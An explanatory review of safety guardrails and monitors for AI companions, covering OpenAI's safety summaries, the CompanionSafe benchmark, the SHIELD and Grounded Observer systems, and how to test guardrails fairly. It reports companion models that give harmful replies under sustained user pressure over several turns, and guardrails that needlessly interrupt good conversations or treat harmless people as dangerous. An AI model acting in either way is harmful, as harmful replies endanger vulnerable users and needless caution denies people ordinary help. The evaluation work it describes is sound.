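OpenAI introduced the summaries in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context better, both within and across conversations. The summaries give ChatGPT information but, unlike the Grounded Observer, don't block anything, so their effect depends on how well ChatGPT responds.

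| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Safe responses up 50% | Safe responses up 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | Safe responses up 39% | Safe responses up 52% |

The post gives no baseline rates, but the size of the gains limits how high they could have been. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before the update, because it can't exceed 100% afterwards. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 72% for the 39% gain, 66% for the 52% gain and 86% for the 16% gain. So at least a third of ChatGPT's responses in the tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short before the update. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these maximums are lower still. The tests used deliberately hard cases, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use.

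The results also don't show what the summaries contributed, because OpenAI changed its policies and the model's training as part of the same work. The summaries are meant to carry information between conversations, so the gains within a single conversation probably came mostly from training. OpenAI could separate the effects of training and the summaries by publishing results for the newly trained model with and without the summaries.

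OpenAI did evaluate the notes themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had a small flaw, or that about 16% scored the minimum of 1 and the rest scored 5. The second would be much worse, because a false note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless person as dangerous in a later conversation.

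The company also checked for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT was needlessly cautious with people who were upset and in no danger.

### Would better models remove the need?

Ramnauth and colleagues built their systems on models older than GPT-4o. In response to the objection that newer models might not need an observer, they argue that stronger models need one more, because they can do more and so have more behaviour to constrain. This is plausible for a system that gains new powers, such as control of a robot. The argument is less convincing for a companion that only talks, and they give no data for it.

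There is good evidence that improving the model itself can prevent many failures. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as AI companions. In 1,300 situations per conversation length, a simulated user pressured each model to behave harmfully. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, did so in 17% of one-turn conversations and 50% of seven-turn conversations. The much newer GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 1.2% and 5.4%, which makes it safer over seven turns than the older model was over one.

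Luna still behaved harmfully 27% of the time in scenarios about infidelity, one of the harms specific to companionship. A general safety score would hide this weakness. The ten models didn't include the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the remaining risk could be lower with those.

Liao and colleagues conclude that safety risks increase as interactions get longer. In their data, this is mainly because more turns gave the models more chances to fail, not because each later reply was riskier. Averaged over the models, 28% of seven-turn conversations became harmful, and 16% of those did so at the first reply, which works out to a first-reply risk of about 4.6%. Among conversations that were still safe, the risk per reply works out to about 6% at turns two and three and 3% at turns six and seven. The weakest models tended to fail early, which lowers the later figures, so the risk for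 a particular model could still rise. But for many of these harms, a guardrail that reads each reply in context might be enough, without measuring gradual drift.

The same researchers trained such a guardrail, CompanionGuard, on the failures they had found. It reads the conversation and the latest reply, then labels the reply safe or names the type of harm. Its labels were correct about 74% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5's (72%). Liao and colleagues tested it only on existing conversations and didn't use it to stop or rewrite replies, so its effect on a live conversation is unknown.

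### When a guardrail interrupts a good conversation

A guardrail that helped with an older model can do more harm than good with a newer one, because most of its interventions may become mistakes. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) report figures that show why in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*. Their system, SHIELD, uses a language model to look for problems such as manipulation or encouraging isolation, and adds a warning when it finds one. They tested it on 498 exchanges of one message and one reply each, so the results don't show how well it follows a conversation.

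A clinician on the research team judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of these (59%) and 22 of the 433 appropriate replies it checked (5.1%), so most of its 60 warnings were justified.

That result depends on how common bad replies are, and they made up 12.9% of replies in the test. If a better model gave a bad reply only 1% of the time and SHIELD stayed as accurate, then in 1,000 replies SHIELD would catch about 6 of the 10 bad ones and interrupt about 50 good ones. Roughly nine warnings in ten would be unnecessary. If false alarms are independent, 93% of conversations with fifty good replies would contain at least one. An unnecessary warning that a companion is being manipulative could spoil the conversation.

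The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the harm. Fifty unnecessary interruptions may be acceptable to prevent six replies that encourage suicide, but not to prevent six that are long-winded. The Grounded Observer allows for this by giving each rule its own tolerance, but a developer still has to measure the false alarms for each rule. The small-talk paper doesn't report how often the observer was right, only how often it intervened.

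### What a fair test needs

To find out whether a guardrail helps, a tester can switch it on at random for half the conversations during the same period, so that both halves contain similar kinds of conversation. When the guardrail is off, the observer can run silently and record what it would have done. The tester can then compare what happens after a flagged reply when the observer corrects it and when it doesn't. Comparing an app before and after an update isn't enough, because the developer may have changed the model too, as may have happened with ChatGPT for Teens.

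With simulated users, the tester can also copy a conversation at the point where the observer flags a problem, then continue it with and without the intervention. The tester should run each version several times. The small-talk system could have supported a similar comparison with human users, because chance partly determined which serious breaches led to a rewrite.

The test should also include simpler alternatives. In one group, the model could get a carefully written prompt that states the observer's rules. In another, it could write a second reply without being told what was wrong with the first. If that works as well as using the observer, the benefit comes from the second try, not the observer's advice.

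The criteria for success should be independent of the guardrail's own rules. If an observer enforces brevity, the tester can measure brevity to check that the observer works, but the main outcome should be something else, such as whether the person felt listened to. Raters should not know the rules or which conversations had the guardrail.

To show that a guardrail prevents drift, a tester has to compare how quickly replies get worse with and without it, as well as how good they are at the start. A guardrail that improves every reply equally is useful, but a better prompt might do the same with fewer resources. A slower decline is evidence that correcting the model during the conversation achieves something that instructions at the start don't.

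People can identify unnecessary interventions only if the system saves the replies it rejected. They can then compare each rejected reply with its replacement, without knowing which is which, and choose the one that suits the conversation better. They should also read some replies that the observer accepted, to find the failures it missed.

Average delay can be misleading when a few replies account for all of the extra waiting. The small-talk observer triggered 23 extra attempts over 250 replies, which is only 9% more writing, but they all fell on 14 replies. If each attempt takes 3 seconds, the average wait rises to about 3.3 seconds, while those 14 replies take nearly 8 seconds on average.

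How much a delay matters also depends on the setting. Of the few people who commented on the small-talk robot's pauses, those talking to the observer version found them thoughtful, while those talking to the plain version found them awkward. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that a delayed reply to an upset child can seem dismissive and make things worse. The tester should therefore measure delays in live conversations, not in videos like those shown to the small-talk robot's online viewers, which were edited to even out most of the pauses.

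Participants should judge the conversation right after it ends and again some weeks later. In the three-week trial of flattery, ratings taken right after each chat would have counted against a guardrail that made the chatbot less agreeable. The later questions should cover the rest of the person's life as well as the chatbot.

Testers can't ethically switch off a guardrail at random for people in danger, but they can use simulated users and prefilled conversations for these cases, or compare two guardrails that experts consider equally safe. Randomised tests with real people don't raise this problem in everyday companionship, where any harm is likely to be minor.
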